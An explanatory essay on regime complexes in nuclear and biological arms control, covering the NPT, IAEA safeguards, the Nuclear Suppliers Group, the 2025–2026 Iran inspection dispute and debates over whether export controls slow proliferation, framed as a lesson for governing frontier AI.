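# Regime complexes in arms control: whether overlapping non-binding and national measures can govern a technology

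## What a regime complex is, and what the nuclear and biological ones contain

States govern nuclear and biological weapons through many separate instruments, which different groups of governments have agreed at different times. Each field has a central treaty, which governments have supplemented with export-control groups, United Nations Security Council resolutions, voluntary pledges and national laws. Laboratories and companies have added their own rules. No single body has authority over all of these measures. Scholars of international relations call such an arrangement a regime complex. Whether many partial measures can govern a technology that no single treaty covers is now a practical question for frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time). Governments and companies have issued many partial measures for frontier AI, but it has no treaty comparable to those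 on weapons.

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) of 1968 and the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) of 1972 are both binding under international law on every state that joins, and nearly every state has joined. The two weapons fields are therefore not examples of voluntary governance, though they are often cited as such. The *NPT Briefing Book 2026* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies counts 191 parties to the NPT, including North Korea, whose withdrawal in 2003 remains legally contested. The BWC reached 190 parties in 2025, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2026).

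Neither field has one treaty that covers all of it. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and together with North Korea they hold about 510 of the roughly 12,190 nuclear warheads that SIPRI estimated for the start of 2026. The United States and Russia hold nearly all the rest. They and the other three nuclear powers that the treaty recognises have promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but they have no deadline for it. The NPT also does not cover missiles or terrorists. The BWC bans all biological weapons but provides no inspectors. These cases can therefore show how far looser measures extend a treaty, but they cannot show directly that such measures would work without one. Any argument that applies them to AI has to account for that difference.

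### Regimes and regime complexes

The standard definition of a regime comes from the political scientist Stephen Krasner, whose *Structural Causes and Regime Consequences* (1982) described regimes as "principles, norms, rules, and decision-making procedures around which actors' expectations converge" on some subject. In his usage, principles are beliefs about facts, causes and right conduct, such as the belief that nuclear war becomes more likely as more states acquire the weapons. Norms are general rights and obligations. Under the NPT, for example, states without nuclear weapons must not acquire them and may use nuclear energy for peaceful ends. Rules are specific, such as the ban on exporting nuclear material to these states except under safeguards, the accounting and inspection by which the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that the material stays in peaceful use. Decision-making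 procedures are how members make and carry out joint choices, for instance through the conferences at which NPT parties review the treaty every five years.

Krasner distinguished regimes from one-off bargains. Members of a regime sometimes give up an immediate advantage because they expect others to do the same later. Both sides in the Korean War observed certain limits, such as not bombing each other's sanctuaries, but Robert Jervis, whom Krasner cites, argued that these did not amount to a regime, because each side observed them only out of short-term self-interest.

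States may not behave this way over weapons. Susan Strange, in an essay that Krasner discusses, argued that so-called regimes collapse easily when bargaining power or perceived interests shift, and that the word "regime" hides the influence of both. Jervis accepted the concept but found few regimes in security, where one state's gain is more often another's loss than it is in trade. Anyone who claims that a weapons regime works therefore has to show that states acted differently than they would have without it, and the existence of agreed rules is weak evidence of that.

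The idea of a regime complex came two decades later, from outside arms control. In *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, Raustiala and Victor (2004) asked who owns seeds and plant genes under international law. They found the answer spread across five institutions: a convention on the rights of plant breeders, the UN's food and agriculture body, a network of crop research centres, the World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property, and a convention on biodiversity. Each had its own members and timetable. When their rules conflicted, no accepted ranking settled which prevailed, and a decision in one forum did not apply in the others or override their decisions. Raustiala and Victor defined a regime complex as an array of partly overlapping institutions, without hierarchy, that govern one subject.

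That definition fits nuclear weapons imperfectly, because the NPT has some precedence. *The Regime Complex for Climate Change* (Keohane and Victor, 2010) proposes a scale that accommodates them better. At one end is a single integrated institution with comprehensive rules, and at the other is a scatter of institutions with no core and few links. Between these are regimes nested around an identifiable core and, more loosely organized, regime complexes, whose parts connect without any overall design. The nuclear field lies somewhere between a nested regime and a regime complex. It therefore seems best to treat hierarchy as a matter of degree, and to require of a regime complex only that no single body has authority over all its parts.

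Keohane and Victor also argued that on climate change, where governments' interests differ widely and much is uncertain, a complex could adapt more easily than any comprehensive treaty those governments were likely to accept. For that reason, they did not regard a complex as a failed treaty. They added that loose coupling is not good in itself, and that a complex still has to meet standards such as coherence, effectiveness and accountability.

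Three further terms describe how the institutions in a complex relate to one another. Hierarchy is the degree to which some institutions accept the right of others to set the rules. The Zangger Committee, a group of nuclear exporters, defers to the NPT in this way, since its list specifies which goods fall under the treaty's export clause. Differentiation is the degree to which institutions do different jobs instead of competing for the same one. The Missile Technology Control Regime, for example, deals with delivery vehicles, which the NPT's export clause does not cover. A focal institution is the one that the others treat as the main authority, and in the nuclear field this is the NPT. For example, India's bid to join the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the larger of the two nuclear exporters' groups, has stalled because India is not a party to the treaty.

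Forum shopping means choosing, among overlapping institutions, the one whose rules suit one's interest. India is again an example. The United States wanted to open civil nuclear trade with India, which had no access to it because it was outside the NPT. Keohane and Victor note that the deal required a new arrangement with the Nuclear Suppliers Group. The group granted an exception in 2008, whereas amending the treaty would have required the consent of many more states.

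Regime shifting means moving an issue from one institution to another to get a different rule. States that had lost patience with the pace of disarmament under the NPT negotiated a separate Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons at the United Nations in 2017. According to Norwegian People's Aid's *World Divided over Nuclear Weapons as Arsenals Grow* (2026), 99 states had signed or joined it by the end of 2025, but no nuclear-armed state had done so.

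### Binding, verified and enforced

A rule is binding if it creates a legal duty, and non-binding if it creates only a political commitment. It is verified if someone other than the state itself checks whether the state complies, and enforced if someone penalizes a state for breaking it. Each of these properties can be present without the others, although discussions of arms control often assume that a treaty comes with inspectors and penalties.

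The BWC is the clearest case of a binding rule without verification. Its parties are legally bound never to develop, produce or stockpile biological weapons, but no inspectorate checks whether they comply. Governments are still discussing what to do about this. SIPRI reports that a working group on strengthening the convention moved from debating concepts to drafting text in 2025, but ended the year in procedural deadlock without adopting a substantive report.

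Nuclear testing in South Asia is nearly the reverse. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in May 1998 and then declared that they would stop. Neither has signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996, which has never entered into force, so each state's moratorium is only a political commitment. A worldwide network of seismic and other stations monitors for tests, and no further test by either state has been established. Outsiders can therefore check this non-binding rule, and both states appear to have kept it for more than a quarter of a century. The declarations may not have caused the restraint, since both governments also had sanctions and each other's reaction to consider. Nor is such restraint secure everywhere. SIPRI lists a possible resumption of nuclear testing among the worries of NPT members at the end of 2025.

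The example of verification without effective enforcement comes from chemical weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention binds 193 states and has its own inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Syria joined in 2013. The organisation's investigators later found that Syria had used chemical weapons several times since 2014, and for about a decade the other members tried and failed to bring it into compliance. That changed only in 2025, when a new Syrian government promised to cooperate. The inspectors had established the violations, but no government or institution was both able and willing to impose penalties severe enough to make Syria comply.

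Enforcement, where it happens, often comes from a different institution than the one whose rule a state has broken. The Security Council has imposed legally binding sanctions on Iran and North Korea over their nuclear activities. The Nuclear Suppliers Group is a non-binding arrangement, but it asks its members to halt all transfers to a state that has breached its binding safeguards agreement. Punishment can also damage verification. When Israel and then the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, they presented the attacks as a way to stop proliferation. SIPRI judged that the attacks undermined that goal by triggering the end of the IAEA's continuous monitoring there.

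### The layers in each field

*Beyond Treaties* (2023), a tutorial from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit organisation in Washington, pairs each gap in the NPT with the arrangement governments devised to fill it. The table takes the same approach to the nuclear and biological fields. Its membership figures for the nuclear and missile clubs and for the Proliferation Security Initiative come from NTI and date from 2023 or shortly before.

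| Field | Layer | Year | Members | Binding? | Who checks | Gap it addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Non-Proliferation Treaty | 1968 | 191, counting North Korea | Yes | IAEA, in states without nuclear weapons | Central treaty against the spread of the weapons |
| Nuclear | Zangger Committee | 1971 | 39 | No | Members themselves | The NPT has no list of goods that require safeguards |
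| Nuclear | Nuclear Suppliers Group | 1974 | 48 | No | Members themselves | Exporters set differing conditions of sale |
| Nuclear | Missile Technology Control Regime | 1987 | 35 | No | Members themselves | The NPT's export clause omits missiles |
| Nuclear | New START | 2010; expired February 2026 | United States and Russia | Yes, until expiry | Each party inspected the other | The NPT sets no ceiling on arsenals |
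| Nuclear | Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons | 2017 | 99 parties and signatories | Yes, for parties | IAEA, for parties' nuclear material | The NPT does not outlaw possession by all states |
| Both | Proliferation Security Initiative | 2003 | 106 | No | No outside body | No treaty provides for stopping illicit shipments |
| Both | Security Council Resolution 1540 | 2004 | All UN members | Yes | A Council committee, from states' own reports | The treaties do not deal with terrorists and smugglers |
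| Biological | Geneva Protocol | 1925 | More than 140 | Yes | No standing body | Use in war |
| Biological | Biological Weapons Convention | 1972 | 190 | Yes | No standing body | The Geneva Protocol left possession lawful |
| Biological | Australia Group | 1985 | 42 states and the European Union | No | Members themselves | The BWC has no common list of sensitive exports |
| Biological | UN Secretary-General's mechanism | 1987 | Any UN member may request an inquiry | No | Experts whom the Secretary-General sends | The BWC has no investigators for alleged attacks |

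National laws and industry rules belong to both complexes as well. They have no row because each holds within one country or one trade.

Nobody planned this collection as a whole. The United States led the creation of the Nuclear Suppliers Group in response to India's first nuclear test, in 1974. The voluntary initiatives of the 1990s and 2000s followed the break-up of the Soviet Union, the attacks of 11 September 2001, and the discovery that the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan had been running an illicit trade in nuclear technology. Founders created each layer in response to the most recent alarm, in whatever form they could get quickly. This helps explain why the layers so rarely have the same members.

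It also helps to explain why the arrangements in the table with the most detailed export rules are small, while those with nearly universal membership mostly lack inspectors. The NPT is the main exception, but its inspections apply mainly to states that have already renounced nuclear weapons. States outside the small export groups resent this system. Members of the Non-Aligned Movement, a forum of 120 countries, often complain that exporters' rules hold back their development and widen the technological divide.

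A list of this kind can make the protection look stronger than it is. New START, the last treaty limiting the American and Russian arsenals, has lapsed. The Global Initiative to Combat Nuclear Terrorism, which the United States and Russia launched in 2006, has suspended its official meetings. NTI also observes that there are few measures of the voluntary initiatives' success, and that governments often keep both successes and failures from the public.

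### How many agreements anyone checks

*What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Tefera, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) uses a database at Uppsala University's Alva Myrdal Centre for Nuclear Disarmament, in Sweden, to sort 128 arms control agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The highest is verified compliance, where an independent body such as the IAEA has rights of access and can confirm what states report. The second is demonstrated compliance, where states report on themselves and nobody checks the reports. The third is consultation, where parties can raise concerns with one another but have no binding procedure for settling them. The lowest level has no oversight.

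Nearly 40% of the agreements, or about fifty, fell into that lowest group, the largest of the four. (A heading in the piece refers to 40% of regulated weapons, but the count is of agreements.) States concluded 17 new agreements with independent verification in the 1990s, none in the 2000s, and two in the 2010s, including New START. Tefera and colleagues regard the missing oversight as a political choice, and they think inspection regimes arise only when rivals combine mutual trust with high mutual vulnerability. But they close by arguing that the most durable regimes came about when adversaries stood to lose everything from undetected cheating, which sounds more like a reason for distrust. The counts by decade are not enough to show which explanation is right.

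The work was also done quickly, in an online research sprint in April 2026. About 60 participants, in more than 20 teams according to the Alva Myrdal Centre's *AMC Data* page, spent two days working with the centre's datasets. Some of the classifications are debatable. Tefera and colleagues list the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks of the 1970s among the achievements of independent inspection, although the agreements from those talks relied on each side's own satellites. The zero for the 2000s may also depend on definitions, since the 2006 treaty that made Central Asia a nuclear-weapon-free zone requires its five members to accept IAEA safeguards. Correcting one or two cases would not change the broad fall from the 1990s, but it might undermine a claim that verification stopped altogether.

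More importantly, these figures count agreements and don't measure their effects. The NPT, with 191 parties, counts once, and so does a pact between two neighbours. An agreement without oversight may fail unnoticed, or it may hold because neither side wants to break it. The database begins in 1817, when Britain and the United States agreed to limit their warships on the Great Lakes. That agreement provided for no inspectors and is still in force.

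## The Non-Proliferation Treaty, its inspections and the nuclear supplier clubs

Unlike most arms control agreements, the NPT has a standing corps of inspectors. They work for the IAEA, an intergovernmental agency in Vienna that is older than the treaty. In 2025 they spent more than 14,000 days in the field, at over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. But the treaty does not list the equipment that exporters may sell only under inspection, and it could not bind exporters that stayed outside it. Groups of exporting states dealt with both gaps by agreeing among themselves what to withhold, which began a dispute with buyers that has lasted half a century.

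### The bargain in Articles 3, 4 and 6

The treaty sorts its parties into two classes. States that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 (the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China) did not have to give up their weapons when they joined. Every other party promises never to acquire any.

Article 3 requires each state without nuclear weapons to accept IAEA safeguards on all its nuclear material in peaceful use. It also bars every party from supplying such a state with nuclear material, or with equipment "especially designed or prepared" to process, use or produce it, unless the material comes under safeguards.

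In return, Article 4 recognises an "inalienable right" to use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, and commits parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and information where they are in a position to help. Much of this technology is dual-use, meaning that it serves both civilian and weapons purposes. With changes, a plant that enriches uranium to the few per cent needed for most power reactors can enrich it to the roughly 90% needed for weapons. Article 4 does not mention enrichment. Iran and many developing countries hold that the right covers it, while the United States has usually denied this. Article 10 allows a party to withdraw at three months' notice, so a state could lawfully build an enrichment plant, run it under inspection, and then leave the treaty and keep the plant.

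Article 6 requires all parties to pursue negotiations in good faith on ending the nuclear arms race and on disarmament. The International Court of Justice advised in 1996 that this includes a duty to conclude them. Nobody can measure good faith in negotiation the way inspectors can check whether the states without nuclear weapons have kept their promise not to divert uranium. Those states once had some leverage because the treaty initially ran for 25 years and they could have let it lapse. They gave up that option in 1995 when they agreed to extend the treaty indefinitely.

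### How the inspectors check a state's account

Safeguards begin with a state declaring its nuclear material and facilities to the IAEA. The state must provide accounting reports on the material, design information on the facilities, and access for inspectors to verify both, according to *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), a report on Iran by the agency's Director General. Iran has declared 22 facilities and one other location.

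Inspectors use the design information to work out where material enters a plant, where it leaves and where someone could remove it unnoticed. They then visit to confirm that the operator has built what the drawings show. Under the original rule, a state normally had to send the design no later than 180 days before nuclear material arrived, when the plant was nearly complete. A later version requires the information as soon as the state decides to build. Iran stopped applying that version in February 2021, so the IAEA has received no early designs for the reactors Iran has since announced.

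The accounting resembles a bank's. For each part of a plant, operators keep a running record of receipts and shipments, and at intervals they measure everything that is physically there. The comparison is simple arithmetic:

material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 1,000 kg of uranium, receives 200 kg and ships 150 kg. Its books should then show a stock of 1,050 kg. If the measured stock is 1,045 kg, 5 kg is unaccounted for. It may not have been taken, because material collects in pipes and filters and every instrument has some error. Inspectors check whether the discrepancy is larger than those causes can explain. At plants that process many tonnes, normal error alone can exceed the amount needed for a weapon, so accounting is not enough there. Inspectors also seal containers, install cameras and take their own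 samples for analysis.

How often inspectors visit depends on how quickly someone could turn the material into a weapon. The Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026) notes that, under International Atomic Energy Agency guidelines, inspectors should verify highly enriched uranium every month. Inspections aim to detect diversion early enough for other governments to respond. Safeguards do not physically prevent a state from taking its own uranium, and under the original safeguards the agency learned little about material that a state had never declared.

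### Iraq and the Additional Protocol

Iraq exposed that weakness. It was a party to the NPT and had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with special powers from the Security Council found a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had gone on at Tuwaitha, a site near Baghdad that IAEA inspectors had visited regularly to check declared material in the buildings Iraq had listed.

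The agency's members responded in 1997 with a model Additional Protocol, which widens what a state reports and where inspectors may go. A state that accepts it must describe its whole nuclear industry, including uranium mines, relevant research, the manufacture of enrichment equipment, and its trade in specialised nuclear goods. Inspectors can ask at short notice to visit places that hold no declared material, and can wipe surfaces there for traces of uranium or plutonium. The agency can use this information to assess whether a state has hidden nuclear activities, as well as whether its declared stocks are intact.

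A state may decline the Additional Protocol. The NPT requires safeguards but does not specify the protocol, and an amendment to make it compulsory would need the consent of every nuclear-weapon state and a majority of all parties. States without nuclear weapons have also been reluctant to accept further inspection while the nuclear-weapon states keep their arsenals. More than 140 states have brought a protocol into force, but Brazil and Egypt have long refused. Iran signed one in 2003 but has never ratified it, and applied it voluntarily for two periods, the second ending in February 2021. The IAEA maintains that without the protocol it cannot give credible assurance that Iran has no undeclared material. Voluntary inspection reveals most about governments with little to hide, although other governments can at least treat a refusal as a reason to look harder at the state that refused.

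### From the inspectors' report to the Security Council

When inspectors find a breach or cannot do their work, the Director General reports to the IAEA's 35-state Board of Governors, which decides whether the facts amount to non-compliance. Because the Board's members are governments, they consider more than the facts. In 2004, South Korea admitted that its scientists had enriched a little uranium without reporting it. The Board expressed serious concern but did not find South Korea in non-compliance.

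When the Board finds a state in non-compliance, the agency's statute obliges it to inform all IAEA members, the Security Council and the General Assembly, but it does not always do so promptly. The Board found Iran in non-compliance in September 2005 and referred it in February 2006, as the Ghanaian news site MyJoyOnline recounted. It took much longer after 12 June 2025, when it found that Iran had failed since 2019 to cooperate over undeclared material and activities at several sites. Israel began bombing Iranian nuclear facilities the next day. According to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), a joint statement with France, Germany and the United States, the Board then repeatedly deferred its report to give Iran time to change course. The four governments concluded that the delay had achieved nothing.

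The IAEA board referred Iran to the UN Security Council on 9 September 2026, by 23 votes to three with eight abstentions. Russia, China and Niger voted against the referral (Murphy, 2026, *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*). Murphy thought the Council was unlikely to take concrete action, because Russia and China can veto it. In October both countries voted against putting the subject on the Council's agenda, but they lost because vetoes do not apply to procedural votes.

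A year earlier, in 2025, Britain, France and Germany had got round the veto to restore UN sanctions on Iran. The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran had suspended these sanctions, but its participants could restore them unless the Security Council voted to keep the suspension. Vetoing that vote would have helped the sanctions return. Russia and China deny that the sanctions are lawfully back in force, and they can weaken them by trading with Iran anyway.

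IAEA inspectors have lost most of their access in Iran. The agency withdrew them for their safety in June 2025, and on 2 July Iran's president signed a law suspending cooperation. The IAEA answered that Iran could not suspend a binding agreement. In Cairo that September, the two sides agreed on procedures for the inspectors' return, but Iran renounced them in November after the IAEA Board passed a resolution criticising it. Some inspections resumed in between. By February 2026 Iran had let inspectors into every undamaged facility at least once, except a power plant still under construction, according to an Associated Press report in Newsday.

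The second war ended that partial recovery. The United States and Israel attacked again on 28 February 2026, and since then inspectors have reached only the Bushehr nuclear power plant, in early June and mid-September. *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites* (Murphy, 2026) reports that the situation was unchanged at the Board's meeting on 19 November. According to a confidential IAEA report quoted by the Associated Press, Iran's position is that talks on inspections cannot proceed under the threat of further American attack. Iran also says it will resume its obligations when conditions allow.

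The material at stake includes 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to up to 60%, the IAEA's estimate for the eve of the 2025 attacks. By an IAEA yardstick, that is enough for about ten weapons if Iran enriched it further. The agency believes that more than 200 kg remains at one site, but it cannot confirm the quantity or say where the rest is. It also does not know the exact location of an enrichment plant at Isfahan that inspectors were due to visit for the first time on the day the bombing began. In November 2026 the agency reported that it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take 'steps' towards inspections*. That conclusion reflects missing evidence and is not a finding that Iran is making a weapon.

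Inspectors found the unexplained uranium traces and documented for years Iran's failures to meet its safeguards obligations. Until June 2025 they knew nearly to the kilogram how much highly enriched uranium Iran had declared. Even with this information, neither the IAEA Board nor the Security Council got Iran to comply. Other states may conclude from the bombing of Iran's facilities that accepting inspectors does not protect a facility from attack, and may be slower to admit them.

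### The 2026 Review Conference

The dispute over Iran also prevented agreement at the NPT's latest Review Conference, which closed in New York on 22 May 2026. These conferences work by consensus, and this was the third in a row to end without an agreed outcome. The United States had blocked agreement in 2015 over a proposed Middle East zone free of weapons of mass destruction, and Russia had blocked it in 2022 over wording about a Ukrainian nuclear plant it had occupied.

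At the 2026 review conference, the immediate obstacle was a sentence in the draft declaring that Iran could never seek, develop or acquire nuclear weapons. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports, citing diplomats, that the American delegation insisted on keeping it. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the drafters had removed an earlier condemnation of the attacks on its facilities. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and did not put the text forward for adoption.

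Removing that sentence would not have settled the argument over Article 6. Flatoff and Kimball report that the five recognised nuclear powers, despite their quarrels, worked together to strip specific disarmament commitments from the draft. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists what delegates dropped or weakened, including language on no first use of nuclear weapons, a successor to New START, a moratorium on producing material for weapons, and keeping nuclear weapons under human control. Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) blames the resistance of the nuclear powers as well as the war.

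The treaty's obligations remain in force despite the conference's failure to adopt a document, as the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, pointed out afterwards. No party withdrew after the similar failures of 2015 and 2022. But the parties have lost their regular means of adapting the treaty and of reassuring one another that the bargain still holds, and the next conference is not due until 2031.

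Members of Iran's parliament debated leaving the treaty in November 2026, Euronews reported in *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026). Bills to withdraw are already before parliament. The chairman of its national security committee said it would pass them quickly if the country's leaders decided to withdraw, according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant in *Iran's parliament is ready to leave the NPT "in the shortest possible time"* (2026). Parliamentarians have threatened this before. The agency can still insist on a legal right to return, but if Iran left the treaty, the safeguards agreement that depends on its membership would also end.

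### The supplier clubs, from the Zangger Committee to the India waiver

Inspectors can monitor a plant only after it is built. The supplier clubs, which are informal groups of exporting states, try to control which plants exist and who owns them.

The supplier clubs began because Article 3 of the treaty was vaguely worded. In 1971 a group of exporters started meeting under a Swiss official, Claude Zangger, to decide which goods counted as "especially designed or prepared" for nuclear use. The Zangger Committee published its list in 1974. Its members call it a trigger list because the sale of any item on it triggers a demand for safeguards. An exporter could no longer win orders by interpreting the treaty more loosely than its rivals. Buyers within the treaty lost little, since they had already accepted inspection of all their nuclear material. But France, a major exporter, was outside both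 the treaty and the committee. Buyers outside the treaty also had to accept safeguards only on their imports and the material that came from them, so they could run other plants without inspection.

India's nuclear test in May 1974 showed that exports supplied for peaceful use could help make a nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied, with heavy water from the United States. India had promised both governments to use them peacefully, and it called the explosion a peaceful one. No inspectors had been at the reactor. From 1975, the United States brought the main exporters, including France, together in London, and by 1978 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had published guidelines that went well beyond the trigger list. Members would require physical protection of nuclear material, control the transfer of know-how, and exercise restraint in selling enrichment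 plants and reprocessing plants, which separate plutonium from used fuel.

The guidelines brought France in and gave rivals less room to compete by offering sensitive plants as part of a reactor sale. They also opened the conflict with Article 4, because a government that had joined the NPT and kept every rule could now find that no exporter would sell it a type of plant that the treaty allowed it to own. Developing countries saw this as a breach of the bargain by a group in which they had no voice. The exporters replied that a right to nuclear energy does not oblige any seller to make a particular sale. The treaty partly supports each side, because the parties promised the "fullest possible" exchange but never settled who judges what is possible.

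For more than a decade after 1978 the group held no plenary meetings. It revived after the discovery that Iraq had equipped its secret programme largely with industrial goods that no nuclear list covered, because ordinary factories use them too. In 1992 the group adopted a second list, for dual-use items. Its members also agreed to sell trigger-list goods to a state not recognised as a nuclear-weapon state only if that state had accepted safeguards on all its nuclear material. This closed the gap that India had used and cut India, Pakistan and Israel off from most nuclear trade. But the dual-use list extended controls to general manufacturing, where a refused export could hold up a factory with no connection to nuclear energy. In 1995 the NPT's members called for more openness about export controls, and the group held seminars to explain itself but did not offer outsiders a vote.

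The members suspended this rule for India in 2008. India pledged to separate its civilian reactors from its military ones, put the civilian ones under safeguards, sign an Additional Protocol and keep its moratorium on testing. Supporters of the waiver argued that partial inspection of a large nuclear industry was better than none. Critics objected that India now enjoyed trade that other countries had earned by giving up nuclear weapons, without limiting its own arsenal. They added that imported fuel for power stations would free India's domestic uranium for bombs. Several smaller members, including Austria, Ireland and New Zealand, resisted before giving way to American pressure.

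Pakistan asked for similar treatment and did not get it. China nevertheless built further reactors there, arguing that it had agreed to do so before it joined the group in 2004. Other members doubted this. The waiver did not cause that sale by itself, but it made it harder for other members to object on principle.

The supplier clubs have sometimes strengthened inspections. Since 2011, a state buying enrichment or reprocessing technology from a member of the Nuclear Suppliers Group has needed an Additional Protocol in force, which gives states a commercial reason to accept an optional measure. For the time being, members also accept a regional inspection arrangement in place of the protocol. This exception suited Argentina and Brazil, which inspect each other and had not adopted the protocol.

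### One export through the system

To see how the group's rules reach a company, suppose a German firm has an order for a high-precision machine tool from an engineering company in a country outside the group. The group's dual-use list covers tools above a certain accuracy. The list does not legally bind the firm, but the European Union copies it into a regulation that does, and German officials decide whether to license the sale under that regulation.

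The firm applies for a licence and states who will use the tool, and for what. Officials then check whether the buyer's work needs such accuracy, whether the buyer has links to a weapons programme, and whether it is likely to resell the tool. Under the guidelines, members should refuse the licence if there is an unacceptable risk of diversion to a nuclear weapon or to a plant without safeguards. A firm selling a tool just below the listed accuracy may still need a licence if officials warn it that the buyer is suspect. This "catch-all control" covers buyers who order slightly inferior goods to avoid the list.

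If Germany refuses a licence, it sends the other members a confidential notice. The buyer may then try a Japanese manufacturer. Japanese officials can see the notice and should consult Germany before they approve essentially the same sale. Without this step, each time a government refused, the order would go to a competitor, and governments would soon stop refusing. Japan could still grant the licence after consulting Germany, because each government makes its own decision.

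All members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group have to agree before it changes a list, admits a state or grants an exception. This protects each member from rules it has not accepted, but it also lets any one member block the rest, as China has done with India's application to join. The group has no penalty for breaking its guidelines. In December 2000 nearly all the other members objected that Russia's planned sale of reactor fuel to India broke them, but Russia delivered the fuel in 2001 and remained a member.

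The buyer can also find a manufacturer or middleman in a country outside the group. Licensing officials in Berlin and Tokyo cannot block such a sale because it never comes before them.

### Whether supply controls slow weapons programmes

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be 15 or 20 nuclear powers by 1975. In 2026 there are nine. South Africa built a small arsenal and gave it up before joining the NPT in 1991.

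These numbers are encouraging, but comparing them with Kennedy's forecast is a poor way to measure the effect of the treaty and export controls. Kennedy was describing what might happen if governments failed to act, and they acted in many ways at once. American protection gave West Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb. South Korea cancelled the purchase of a French reprocessing plant in the 1970s after the United States threatened the two countries' wider relationship, and it is hard to separate the effect of export policy from that of the alliance.

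In *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016), Fuhrmann and Lupu statistically tested the objection that the states that join the NPT are merely those that never wanted nuclear weapons. They estimated how likely each state was to join, given its circumstances, and accounted for this when comparing members with non-members. Members were still less likely to pursue nuclear weapons. The result depends on how well the model captures governments' private intentions, which nobody observes directly.

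Two studies from 2009 reached different conclusions about which nuclear exports contribute to proliferation. Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb*, found that states which received sensitive help, such as enrichment plants or weapon designs, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons, but that ordinary civilian assistance had no such effect. Fuhrmann, in *Spreading Temptation*, examined more than 2,000 civilian cooperation agreements and found that these too raised the likelihood of a weapons programme, especially where the recipient faced a security threat. Kroenig's result would justify controls on a short list of goods, but if Fuhrmann is right, the peaceful trade that Article 4 encourages also contributes to proliferation. Neither result is secure, because very few states have built a bomb and suppliers do not choose their customers at random.

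A. Q. Khan's network is the best-known failure of the controls. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, worked in the Netherlands in the 1970s for a contractor to a European enrichment company, and took home designs for gas centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Pakistan then bought many of the parts from European firms, whose governments often did not control exports of those parts. From the late 1980s, Khan's associates sold the technology to other countries. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) traces its spread from the Netherlands to Pakistan and then to Libya, Iran and North Korea. The network used traders in Dubai and a factory in Malaysia, both outside the member states of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Its exposure in 2003 and 2004 led the Security Council to pass Resolution 1540, which requires every country to have export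 controls.

R. Scott Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and a former adviser to the US State Department, argued in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014) that even developing countries may now have the technical ability to produce weapons material for themselves. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s and has changed little since, while engineering skills and manufacturing tools have spread and improved. According to Nextgov's *Expert: Curbing Tech Transfers Isn't Stopping Nuclear Proliferation* (2014), Kemp found that 14 countries had obtained centrifuges with only modest technical and human resources, and that lack of access to technology had stopped being a real constraint in the 1970s and 1980s. He argued that today's controls would not have stopped those earlier programmes. He added that secret centrifuge plants are extremely hard to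 detect, and recommended that governments turn their attention to why states want nuclear weapons.

Jenkins wrote in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation* that the question had divided American nuclear specialists since 1945 and that one article was unlikely to resolve it, though he took Kemp's conclusion seriously. One reason to doubt the stronger version of that conclusion is that the governments that most worried exporters did not act as though they could manage alone. Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and Libya all went to great trouble to buy abroad. Libya spent years and large sums on Khan's goods and still had no working enrichment plant when it gave up the programme in December 2003. A country may appear to have enough engineers but lack an organisation that can use them.

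Nuclear weapons programmes have also become slower, though not necessarily because of export controls. In *Botching the Bomb* (2012), Hymans calculated that successful projects begun before 1970 took about seven years on average, and later ones about 17. He attributed most of the difference to bad management, since the later projects tended to be under rulers who interfered with their scientists. Export controls tightened over the same period, so the timing alone does not show which explanation is right. The two may also have combined, if badly run laboratories were less able to make the parts they could not buy.

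The other reason to keep controls is that they generate evidence. A programme that has to import leaves traces in orders, payments and shipments, and American and British intelligence services followed such traces into Khan's network before intercepting centrifuge parts bound for Libya. A state that could do without imports, as Kemp expects, would leave far fewer. Inspectors looking for a hidden plant would then depend more on the wider access that the Additional Protocol gives them, which applies only in countries that have agreed to it.

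## Stopping theft and smuggling through Resolution 1540, interdiction and summit pledges

The NPT is a bargain between governments, and it does not require them to guard their uranium against thieves or to make it a crime for citizens to sell centrifuge parts abroad. This gap alarmed governments after 1991, when the Soviet Union broke up and left nuclear weapons in four countries and poorly guarded material at many sites, and again after the attacks of September 2001. NTI, citing the IAEA, says a bomb needs only about 8 kg of plutonium or 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and it counts 22 countries that hold at least a kilogram of such material.

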